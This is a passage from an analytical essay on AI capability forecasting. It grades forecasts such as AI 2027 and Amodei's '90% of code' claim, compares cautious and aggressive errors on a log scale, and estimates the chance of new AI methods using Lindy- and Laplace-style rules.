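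In 1960, an engineer who knew what engines could withstand, helped by an economist who knew what buyers would pay for, might have foreseen the limit on airspeed, which a curve fitted to the airspeed records wouldn't have revealed. Astral Codex Ten argues that people who predict a ceiling for AI should likewise explain which input will run out and how they have accounted for the growth of data centres and algorithms. Otherwise, the essay argues, they should use the rule that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

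Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Naam objects that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't yet check how easily METR could have missed the next limit.

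## Forecasts that were too high, and how the errors compare

Conservative forecasts can be as wrong as aggressive ones. They have been more wrong about benchmark scores and mathematics, while aggressive forecasts have been more wrong about how soon AI would take over whole jobs and how much it would speed up its users' work. The errors are hard to compare because they are in different units and because a forecast for next year can be checked long before a forecast for 2050.

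### The AI 2027 scenario

Of the aggressive forecasts, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has been graded in the most detail. It tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over all its programming early in 2027 and leads within the year to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. It includes figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and other measures, so readers could check whether real progress was as fast as the story predicted.

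In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, giving a multiplier for each of 15 numerical predictions. The multiplier works like the pace ratio, so it is 0.65 if progress that the scenario predicted would take six and a half months took ten. The graders averaged within categories first and then across them, which gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, or roughly 65%. The direct average of the 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Both were higher because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The graders thought computing power was a poor guide to ability, and they chose the method that gave the lower result.

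Programming scores were among the measures that improved more slowly than predicted. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. The predicted 85% was also slightly above the real maximum implied by OpenAI's audit of the benchmark. OpenAI's valuation reached the predicted $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.

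Revenue has been higher than in the scenario, even though the people who wrote it expected superintelligence within three years. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion. The gap is wider for September 2026, when the scenario's largest AI company has annual revenue of $38 billion and Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion.

The result for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

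In the scenario, AI also makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The graders marked this forecast as behind, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up already was at the start of 2025. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project (2026) said this arguably makes the grade too harsh, since the speed-up did grow during the year, from a lower base than they had thought.

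The graders judged most of the scenario's non-numerical predictions to be on pace. One exception was the prediction that OpenBrain would lead its rivals by three to nine months, since the actual gap between the top American companies was two months at most. These grades are more subjective than the numerical ones. For instance, the graders accepted that developers now update their models "frequently", but a reader objected that the scenario had never defined the word.

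In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as the central figure. It also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the very slow SWE-bench result, so part of the rise may come from this change.

A score below 100% was likely even if the forecasters had judged the odds well. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because it was the most likely year for the events they described, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace human programmers was 2030. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the event will usually happen after the most likely year.

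The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and seem to have overcorrected. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead found that AI programming had progressed faster than they expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and then in August to November 2027.

By November, research speed-up no longer looked slow. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, their most aggressive model had put the chance of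 a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The new estimate is still uncertain, given METR's wide range and Anthropic's redactions.

### "90 percent of the code"

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months AI might be "writing essentially all of the code". People often quote the second statement without the "might", presenting a possibility as a forecast.

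Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably grades his prediction as one about Anthropic, because it did much worse as a prediction about all professional programming. The result also depends on which code is counted. AI was writing a high share of the scripts that programmers run once and throw away before it was writing a high share of the code they merge into a shared codebase.

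Seven months after the forecast, Amodei told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but then added that it held "on many teams", not uniformly. Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code, or closer to 90% if every useful script was counted. In January 2026, Fortune quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code.

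The company's formal figures were lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) adds that the company's leaders put the share above 90% if scripts and experiments count. A securities filing then put Claude's share of contributions to the codebase at over 90% for September, according to a brief from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

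If the filing's "contributions" are roughly the same as merged code, Claude's share passed 90% between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after the forecast. Amodei was right about where the share was heading but expected it to get there about three times too fast. Redwood Research's more sceptical guess of 9 to 15 months was probably still a little early.

The share rose from about 3% to about 50% in October 2025, so a forecast of no change would have been about 47 points too low, while Amodei's forecast of 90% was about 40 points too high. Redwood Research suggests reading his words as a 65% chance within six months. That reading gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 for giving a 50% chance.

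### Radiologists and programmers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger that tracks public predictions, marks his forecast as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there still weren't enough to meet demand.

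The number of employed radiologists is a good test of Hinton's career advice, and a medical student who followed it would have avoided a profession that was short of staff. But it is a poor test of his forecast about how well software would read scans, because a program could read a certain kind of scan better than most radiologists while hospitals kept hiring them. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton based his career advice on a forecast about reading images, without forecasting how hospitals would use the software.

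METR measured a similar gap in a randomized trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI tools for. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was available. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their working time by about 20%.

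A forecast of no effect would have been off by 19 percentage points instead of 43. But the trial tested a few experts working on code they already understood, with the tools of early 2025, so it was not good evidence about beginners or later models. A newer METR study, which Lifland and colleagues cite, found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it.

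### One scale for both kinds of error

The pace ratio $R$ puts these forecasts beside the cautious ones, with its logarithm as the measure of error:

$$\text{error} = \log_2 R.$$

The errors are on a logarithmic scale because averaging plain ratios gives more weight to forecasts that were too slow. A forecast that was too fast by a factor of two has a ratio of 0.5, and one that was too slow by the same factor has a ratio of 2. Their average is 1.25, which would make the forecasts look too cautious overall even though the two errors are the same size. On the logarithmic scale the errors are −1 and +1, which average zero. Each unit is one doubling, and a positive error means that progress was faster than forecast.

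| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Pace ratio | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024: famous open problem in mathematics | about 29 years | 21 to 23 months | 15 to 17 | +4.0 |
| Median LEAP expert, 2025: 75% on FrontierMath | about 5 years | about 1 year | about 5 | +2.3 |
| AI 2027, as graded in summer 2026 | 7.5 months | 10 months | 0.75 | −0.4 |
| AI 2027, as graded in February 2026 | 6.5 months | 10 months | 0.65 | −0.6 |
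| Programmers in METR's trial | 76 minutes | 119 minutes | 0.64 | −0.6 |
| Hinton: AI replaces radiologists | 5 years | over 10 years | below 0.5 | below −1 |
| Amodei: 90% of Anthropic's code | 3 to 6 months | 14 to 18 months | about 0.28 | −1.8 |

The AI 2027 times illustrate the overall rate. The trial times are for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI. Amodei's row uses the midpoint of each range.

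A cautious forecast has the largest error, more than twice Amodei's when measured in doublings. Different definitions could change the numbers a good deal. In the mathematics row, the ratio is 17 if the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 counts, and 15 if the result has to be the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Under the Clay institute's two-year rule, the ratio would be at most 8, which would still be an error of three doublings.

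The FrontierMath ratio depends on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of that year, and on how much correcting faulty problems in June 2026 raised the scores. Hinton's ratio concerns the profession, though his words were about performance. Taken literally, Amodei's forecast has an error between −2.6 (3 months forecast, 18 actual) and −1.2 (6 months forecast, 14 actual). If he meant all the world's code, the forecast has probably still not come true.

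Measuring errors as the ratio of forecast time to actual time also makes large errors easier to record for cautious forecasts. If someone forecasts that an event will take 30 years and it takes two, the ratio is 15. A six-month forecast would be wrong by the same factor if the event took seven and a half years, but people have hardly been making such short-term AI forecasts for that long. If someone says an event will never happen and it does, the ratio is infinite. Nobody can show the opposite extreme, a ratio of zero, because an overdue event may still happen.

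On this scale, cautious forecasts were at least as far off as bold ones in these seven cases, but the cases weren't chosen at random, so they can't give an average error for either group. The scale also treats a factor of two as equally serious however long the forecast period, though being three months late and being fifteen years late may matter very differently to someone making a decision.

### Why tallies of predictions mislead

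By August 2026, five of the 12 forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger's list had settled and only one had come true, which looked bad for optimists. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and forecasts by Amodei and Hinton.

All five settled forecasts were bold ones, partly because bold forecasts have early dates and so are settled first. In a hypothetical case, ten people predict when AI will reach some milestone, one for each year from 2027 to 2036, and it happens in 2032. At the end of 2030, four forecasts have failed and the other six are open. Every known error is a forecast that was too early, although the group's median forecast was almost exactly right. The four forecasts that were too late can be identified only when the milestone arrives.

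An event in 2026 can refute a prediction of "not before 2050", but nobody can confirm the prediction until 2050. Unless it is refuted, the forecaster has no failures or successes until then, which can look like a good record next to that of a colleague who has been wrong twice.

The site also says that it logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and cautious forecasts are rarely loud. The one success on its list is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win IMO gold by 2025, but the more cautious estimate from Paul Christiano, who took the other side, isn't listed as a miss.

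Lists of milestones that AI has already reached have the opposite bias. Suppose a forecaster expects twenty milestones in 2032, and the real dates scatter evenly around that year. In 2030, all the milestones that have happened are early ones, so the forecaster looks too cautious. This bias affects the mathematics row above and the finding that all nine milestones reached soon after the 2022 AI Impacts survey came earlier than respondents expected. A milestone reached within months of a survey will nearly always come earlier than a forecast of several years.

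A fairer test also counts the milestones that haven't happened. If respondents' 90% intervals had been right, about 5% of the 32 milestones, or one to two, should have come before their intervals began, but eight did. ChatGPT met several of the eight at once, so they aren't independent, but selection alone doesn't explain the result. The same correction for aggressive forecasts is to include those that haven't yet come true, with a limit such as Hinton's "below 0.5".

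More bold forecasts can soon be checked. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The results of 2026 show substantial progress towards this in mathematics, but the forecast covers most disciplines. If it fails, tallies will include another forecast that was too high in 2027, while people who answered "not before 2040" will have years to wait before their forecasts can be confirmed.

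Both camps were also overconfident. Carlini (2025), a computer scientist, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 and requested 90% confidence intervals. On a question about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could fall inside more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected mass unemployment and among people who thought language models would never be useful. Some readers gave upper limits for 2027 that he thought models had probably passed before he asked. Those forecasts were too low because the readers hadn't kept up with the news, whatever they believed about new methods.

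### Ability and use

Cautious forecasts have been more accurate about AI's economic effects than about its abilities. The forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and programming were mostly right, as Todd was, that economic output and employment would hardly change by now.

But some cautious forecasts of AI use have been too low. Todd reports that most of LEAP's forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI's effect on total output remained small despite this faster adoption and spending.

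These facts are compatible, as a rough calculation shows. If AI raises productivity by Acemoglu's 17.6% on the 5.7% of tasks it assists, the gain for the whole economy is

$$0.057 \times 0.176 \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1%, spread over several years. That would be hard to pick out from everything else that moves national output. The 5.7% is already more than the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expected to be worth automating over ten years, though assisting with a task is less than automating it and he weighted tasks by wages. A forecaster could therefore be too low on adoption within two years and still look right about growth.

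Programming at Anthropic shows the same gap inside one company. Its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and more than 45 times as much by the third quarter, according to the filing. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, The Decoder reports. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output, and Anthropic thinks the real number is somewhat lower. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work and a 50% gain in productivity. METR's trial is a reason to distrust all such self-reports, since its programmers thought they were working faster when they were slower.

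One reason for the gap is that AI makes it cheap to produce code of little value. Another is that writing code is only part of the job. If an engineer spends half the week on it and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the whole week's work goes only

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/8} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast, and even instant code would give no more than a factor of two. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The estimate can come out higher under other assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure and found that all of them put the gain in a researcher's total output above two. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

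Forecasts of how widely AI will be used also depend on how fast organisations change, which no benchmark measures. A hospital, for example, has to buy a system, work out who is liable for its mistakes and reorganise around it, and a new AI method does little to shorten those steps. So it was reasonable to expect rapid progress in ability but little economic effect by 2026. Forecasters who expected this have been right for about eighteen months, which is much too short a time to confirm the cautious forecasts for 2030 or 2040.

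## Estimating the chance that a new method arrives

A forecast for 2030 or 2040 that assumes no new methods gives a probability of zero to someone inventing one by then. Few forecasters who make this assumption would bet at those odds. To do better, a forecaster needs to estimate how likely a new method is to arrive in time and how much it would add.

### What new methods have added

A new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of ten if the old method would need ten times as much computing power to match it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies this measure to OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. To match o1 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times as much computing power in its main training run. Other models and tests also gave gains of around ten, though the estimates for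 Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100. In those models, about half the gain came from reasoning training and half from letting the model work longer on each question. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

Estimates of how much progress comes from better algorithms and data vary widely. On the combined scale built by Ho and colleagues, leading models gain about 0.55 units a year. With computing power held fixed, they would have gained about 0.3, because better algorithms and data cut the computing power needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. The 0.3 is slightly more than half of the total gain, but its plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the total.

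Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, find a much smaller share. They compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The computing power used to train the top models grew about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power. A tenfold increase adds 0.79 logits to a score, so the growth in computing power added about 2.9 logits and the shared improvements about 0.7. They attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of leading models to computing power, and warn that progress may slow significantly if growth in computing power slows.

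The choice of models probably explains part of the disagreement. The first leading model in this comparison is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already available. GPT-4 had used far more computing power and scores 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index, so computing power at the true frontier grew less than 5,000-fold. The last is GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, so the comparison of top models leaves out the most recent new method.

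A small number of methods may account for most of the gains from better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency at the scale of 2023. Replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together the two make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

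Both changes give larger gains at larger scale. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. A forecaster who assumes that scaling stops therefore also excludes future gains from methods that already exist. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the exact factors are uncertain, because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations and the 2023 figures extrapolate to 10²³.

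That essay's best guess is that algorithms and data together improve efficiency about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and it suggests that much of this comes from better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates far smaller gains from learning algorithms alone, namely the transformer and perhaps a tenfold improvement in total since 2018. If the lower estimate is right, new methods have mattered less than people think, so a forecast that assumes none will appear would lose less accuracy. But that forecast should then also predict more progress from scaling and data than conservative forecasts usually do.

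### The speed-up of 2024

Progress on Epoch AI's index became almost twice as fast in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The scores rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The faster pace has since continued. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the top score rose from 154 in November 2025 to 166 in September 2026, or about 14.5 points a year.

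Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeats the exercise on four measures, judging each curve by how well it predicted results later than the data it was fitted to. Progress sped up on the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. Two separate lines fitted these measures best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an unusual programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The three measures that showed a speed-up rely heavily on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check, so the speed-up may not extend to other work.

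Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the speed-up, but the dates don't fit perfectly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* places the change in METR's data in February or March 2024, about half a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and several models without reasoning training also fit the faster trend. Laboratories may have used reinforcement learning to train models on programming before those models wrote out long chains of reasoning. The date is also uncertain. When Ho and colleagues tested their own method for detecting speed-ups on simulated data that contained none, it still found one 38% of the time.

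The September 2024 trend line of Ho and colleagues was only slightly too low, although every model that later set a record was a reasoning model. A forecaster could therefore have done well without knowing that the new method was coming. But the line's data already included some months of the faster pace that began in April 2024. A forecaster who had extended only the earlier pace would have expected 0.35 units a year instead of the actual 0.69. That forecast would have been about six months behind after one year, and about a year and a half behind after three years if the faster pace had lasted. Missing a new method therefore causes a much larger error in a long forecast than in a short one.

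### How long a state of affairs lasts

The simplest estimate of when the next method will arrive uses only the time since the last one. Suppose that a state of affairs will last $N$ years in total and has lasted $T$ years so far. If nothing is known about where the present falls in that span, the fraction already over, $u = T/N$, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The state lasts at least $t$ more years if $N \geq T + t$, which is the same as $u \leq T/(T+t)$. The chance of that is

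$$P(\text{lasts } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

When $t = T$ the chance is one half, so the median forecast is that the state will last as long again as it already has. Astral Codex Ten recommends this rule, which it calls Lindy's Law, for trends nobody understands. If the era of scaling has lasted seven years, the chance that it ends within two more is $1 - 7/9$, or 22%. The transformer is nine years old, so by the same formula the chance of an equally important advance within three years is $1 - 9/12$, or 25%.

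The rule can also use several past advances. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, assume that events arrive at random at an unknown average rate of $\lambda$ a year. Before seeing any data, they weight each possible rate in proportion to $1/\lambda$, because this is the only weighting that gives the same answer whether time is measured in days or in years. After $n$ events in $T$ years, the chance of no event in the next $t$ years is

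$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{T^n}{\Gamma(n)}\,\lambda^{n-1}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda = \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^n.$$

The first factor is the chance of no event if the rate is $\lambda$, and the rest is how plausible that rate is given the record. Astral Codex Ten dates modern deep learning to 2010. Three advances on its list have come in the sixteen years since: the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning training in 2024. Deep learning itself isn't counted because the sixteen years are measured from its start. The chance of no further advance within three years is $(16/19)^3$, about 60%, which leaves about 40% for at least one.

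The two formulas are not quite consistent. With no events on record, $n$ is zero and the second formula gives a 100% chance that nothing will ever happen. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary event, which turns the second formula back into the simple rule. They recommend adding it in every case for consistency, though they acknowledge this makes the forecasts aggressive. Counting four events instead of three raises the chance of an advance within three years from 40% to 50%.

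### Which advances to count

The answer depends more on the choice of advances than on the imaginary event.

| What the forecaster counts | Record | Chance within 3 years | With the imaginary event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances as large as the transformer, since 2017 | 0 in 9 years | – | 25% |
| Every listed advance since deep learning | 3 in 16 years | 40% | 50% |
| Every listed advance since the transformer | 2 in 9 years | 44% | 58% |
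| Every listed advance since the first neural networks | 5 in about 70 years | 19% | 22% |
| Advances as large as reasoning training, since 2024 | 0 in 2 years | – | 60% |

The first row assumes that nothing since 2017 has matched the transformer. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training may have, at least on some benchmarks. If so, the last comparable advance came in 2024, and the chance of another within three years rises from 25% to 60%. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer is worth a factor of 352 at modern scale, which is much larger than a tenfold gain from reasoning. The measured size of an advance depends on the scale and the tasks, so a forecaster should decide how large an advance must be to count before calculating the chance of one.

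The start date affects the estimate most when it brings a long quiet period into the record. Moving it from 2010 to 2012 raises the estimate only from 40% to 44%, but moving it back to the 1950s halves the 40%, because Astral Codex Ten lists nothing between 1967 and 2010. Those decades belong in the record only if today's field, with its money and computing power, still resembles the field of the 1970s. It mostly doesn't, which favours the later start dates, but 2010 is also a convenient choice for anyone who already expects fast progress.

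If someone had applied the rule to its own list at the end of each year from 2011 to 2023, the average forecast would have been a 38% chance of an advance within three years. This calculation starts the clock in 2010 and uses the imaginary event only while there are no real ones to count. An advance came in eight of the thirteen three-year periods, or 62%. The Brier score would have been 0.39, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

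The rule was therefore too cautious over this period, but the evidence is weak because the thirteen periods overlap and contain only three separate advances. People also drew up the list afterwards, by tracing how today's most successful systems came about. A forecaster in 2012 wouldn't have known which new ideas would be on it.

### Whether the past rate will hold

A constant average rate is a strong assumption for a field that has grown as quickly as AI. If advances now arrive at $k$ times their past rate, the chance of none becomes

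$$\left(\frac{T}{T+kt}\right)^n.$$

Given three advances in sixteen years, the chance of another within three years is 40%. Doubling the rate of advances raises that chance to 62%, and halving the rate lowers it to 24%.

Astral Codex Ten expects new methods to arrive at a faster rate. The essay argues that as easy discoveries run out, a field usually attracts enough new researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant. But the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems now contribute too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues found that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. This supports the expectation of a faster rate, although improving existing methods faster doesn't necessarily bring the next major one sooner.

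Adding researchers may also help less than proportionally. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's research on software progress argues that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by how well people or machines can divide work and recombine results. Testing ideas also takes computing power, and Epoch AI cites a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." METR (2026) finds it hard to tell how much AI is speeding up algorithmic progress. It studied a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. That is cheap, but even a long series of 1% improvements isn't equivalent to inventing a new method such as the transformer.

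An advance also has to reach working systems before it affects a forecast. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that delay to scaling up, which laboratories have now done, so the next method could spread faster. The list dates the transformer by its invention in 2017, but its 2022 and 2024 entries by the release of products based on older ideas. Training on human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, so both had to wait for larger models. If a forecaster counts inventions and allows a year for each to reach working systems, only inventions from the first two of the next three years count, and the 40% falls to 30%. But this calculation ignores the possibility that the method that matters in 2028 has already been published.

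*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises the simple rule for giving too much weight to very long waits. Applied in 1993 to the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, the rule implied a 5% chance that it would keep publishing for more than 2,337 further years. Applied to the transformer, it gives a 10% chance that nothing as important will appear for another 81 years. Forecasters can correct for this by including what is known about the relevant time scales. For example, someone certain that an equal advance will come within 50 years should raise the chance of one within three years from 25% to about 30%. The correction is small for short forecasts and much larger for forecasts of several decades.

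*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that rules of this kind usually overstate the chance of unprecedented events, because they start by assuming the event is fairly likely. This matters little when estimating the chance of another advance like those on the list, but a great deal for a method that would let AI do everything people can, because no past advance has come close to that.

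### Obstacles and ways round them

People who expect further advances can argue that obstacles are easier to see than ways around them. An expert can name a limit on the current method, such as a shortage of training data, and often estimate when it will slow progress, but usually can't name the method that will overcome it, because nobody has tried that method yet or it still looks unpromising. Forecasts based on known limits will then be too low, even when those limits are real. A trend can also continue after the original explanation for it no longer applies.

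The events of 2024 fit this argument well. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that growth in computing power for the main training run "stalled out", and that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, took its place from late 2024. Those who saw the obstacle were largely right, yet scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise faster.

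However, we can't tell from this argument when the next method will come. Growth that depends on successive methods can stall for long periods between them, and AI research went through two periods of reduced funding and interest between the 1970s and the 1990s. Some trends end. The growth rate of world population rose for centuries but has been falling since the 1960s, and nothing has replaced the high birth rates that drove the growth. People also remember the trends that survived their obstacles better than the ones that didn't, so famous examples can't show how often people find a way around an obstacle.

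Nothing guarantees that a new method will arrive when the present one runs out. OpenAI's published results, as analysed in Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, suggest that training models to reason through reinforcement learning typically takes 10,000 times as much computing power to match the gain from giving a model 100 times as much to answer a question. Developers could manage such increases at first because they started from a very low level, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. Most further gains would then have to come from longer reasoning on each question, which users pay for every time.

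Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the cost of any ability falls quickly. A task that is too expensive for AI this year may be cheap next year, even if the hardest tasks are always expensive. This weakens Ord's conclusion about usefulness more than his conclusion about the frontier. The index shows no slowdown so far, but we can't tell from it whether reasoning training still scales or laboratories have added something they haven't published.

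Even if Ord is right about the limit, its effect on the chance of a new method is unclear. Laboratories would turn to proposals they already have, as Astral Codex Ten expects, and would put more money and staff into the search. But needing a new method doesn't make any proposal work, and a laboratory that has neglected alternatives for years may find that none of them is ready. Both arguments are compatible with a chance of around 40% or 50% over three years. They are much harder to reconcile with the 0% implied by assuming no new method, or the 100% implied by treating the trend as certain.

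### Erdil's estimate from the brain

Erdil suggests estimating the chance from the resources a task requires rather than from a list of past advances. He treats the human brain as proof that those resources are enough. He accepts that extending a trend often works for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but there is no trend to extend for tasks it can't do at all. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, mentions neither programming nor mathematics, which had become two of AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

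The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so learning up to that age takes about 10²⁴ operations. Leading AI systems passed that number of operations in training around 2023, and for most tasks they can have as much data as a person sees. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil estimates from the size of the genome that such an algorithm would take up much less than 100 megabytes. He also estimates from thermodynamics that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to produce the brain's algorithm.

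He then asks how much computing power people will have to spend before they find an equally good algorithm. By early 2025 they had spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between that total and 10⁴⁵. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it crosses three of the remaining 15 to 19 tenfold ranges, and the chance of success is

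$$\frac{3}{45-30} = 20\% \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{3}{45-26} \approx 16\%.$$

He starts with 20% and halves it because the model itself may be wrong, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks this is too low, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training than a brain gets.

The calculation works like the simple rule with computing power in place of years, but its upper limit avoids the problem of endless waits. The result also depends heavily on that limit. With a limit of 10³⁹ operations, for instance, the first figure rises from 20% to 33%. The brain shows that a good algorithm exists and roughly how large it is, but it gives little information about how quickly people will find one, so the assumption that every tenfold range is equally likely is a guess.

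Erdil's 10% is the chance of matching the brain in every area within about five years, while the 40% from past advances is the chance of one more advance like the last three within three years, so the two estimates don't conflict. To use either number in a combined forecast, a forecaster also needs the chance that the advance would be enough for the task in question. For example, reasoning training greatly improved AI's results in mathematics but barely changed them on Epoch AI's tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken.

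## Combining conservative and aggressive forecasts

A forecaster who has estimated whether a new method would be enough for a task can turn conditional forecasts into a plain one. Take a milestone three years away and the 40% chance of another advance by then, which came from counting past advances. Suppose the milestone has a 5% chance without a new method and a 50% chance with one. (The 50% allows for a method that comes late or doesn't help with this task.) If $q$ is the chance of a new method, and $a$ and $b$ are the chances of the milestone without and with one, the combined forecast is

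$$(1-q)\,a + q\,b = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.23.$$

A forecaster who quotes only the 5% estimate may be right about present methods, but readers will plan around that figure when the real chance is nearly 25%.

Of the 23 points, 20 come from the case with a new method. Doubling the estimate for present methods from 5% to 10% would raise the total only to 26%. Reasonable ways of counting gave both 25% and 60% for the chance of a new method, and moving from the lower figure to the higher one raises the total from 16% to 32%. Refining the estimate for present methods is therefore less useful than refining the chance of a new method, although the estimate for present methods often has the most data behind it.

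The same calculation works with more conditions. Suppose there is also a 70% chance that scaling brings further gains, whether or not a new method appears.

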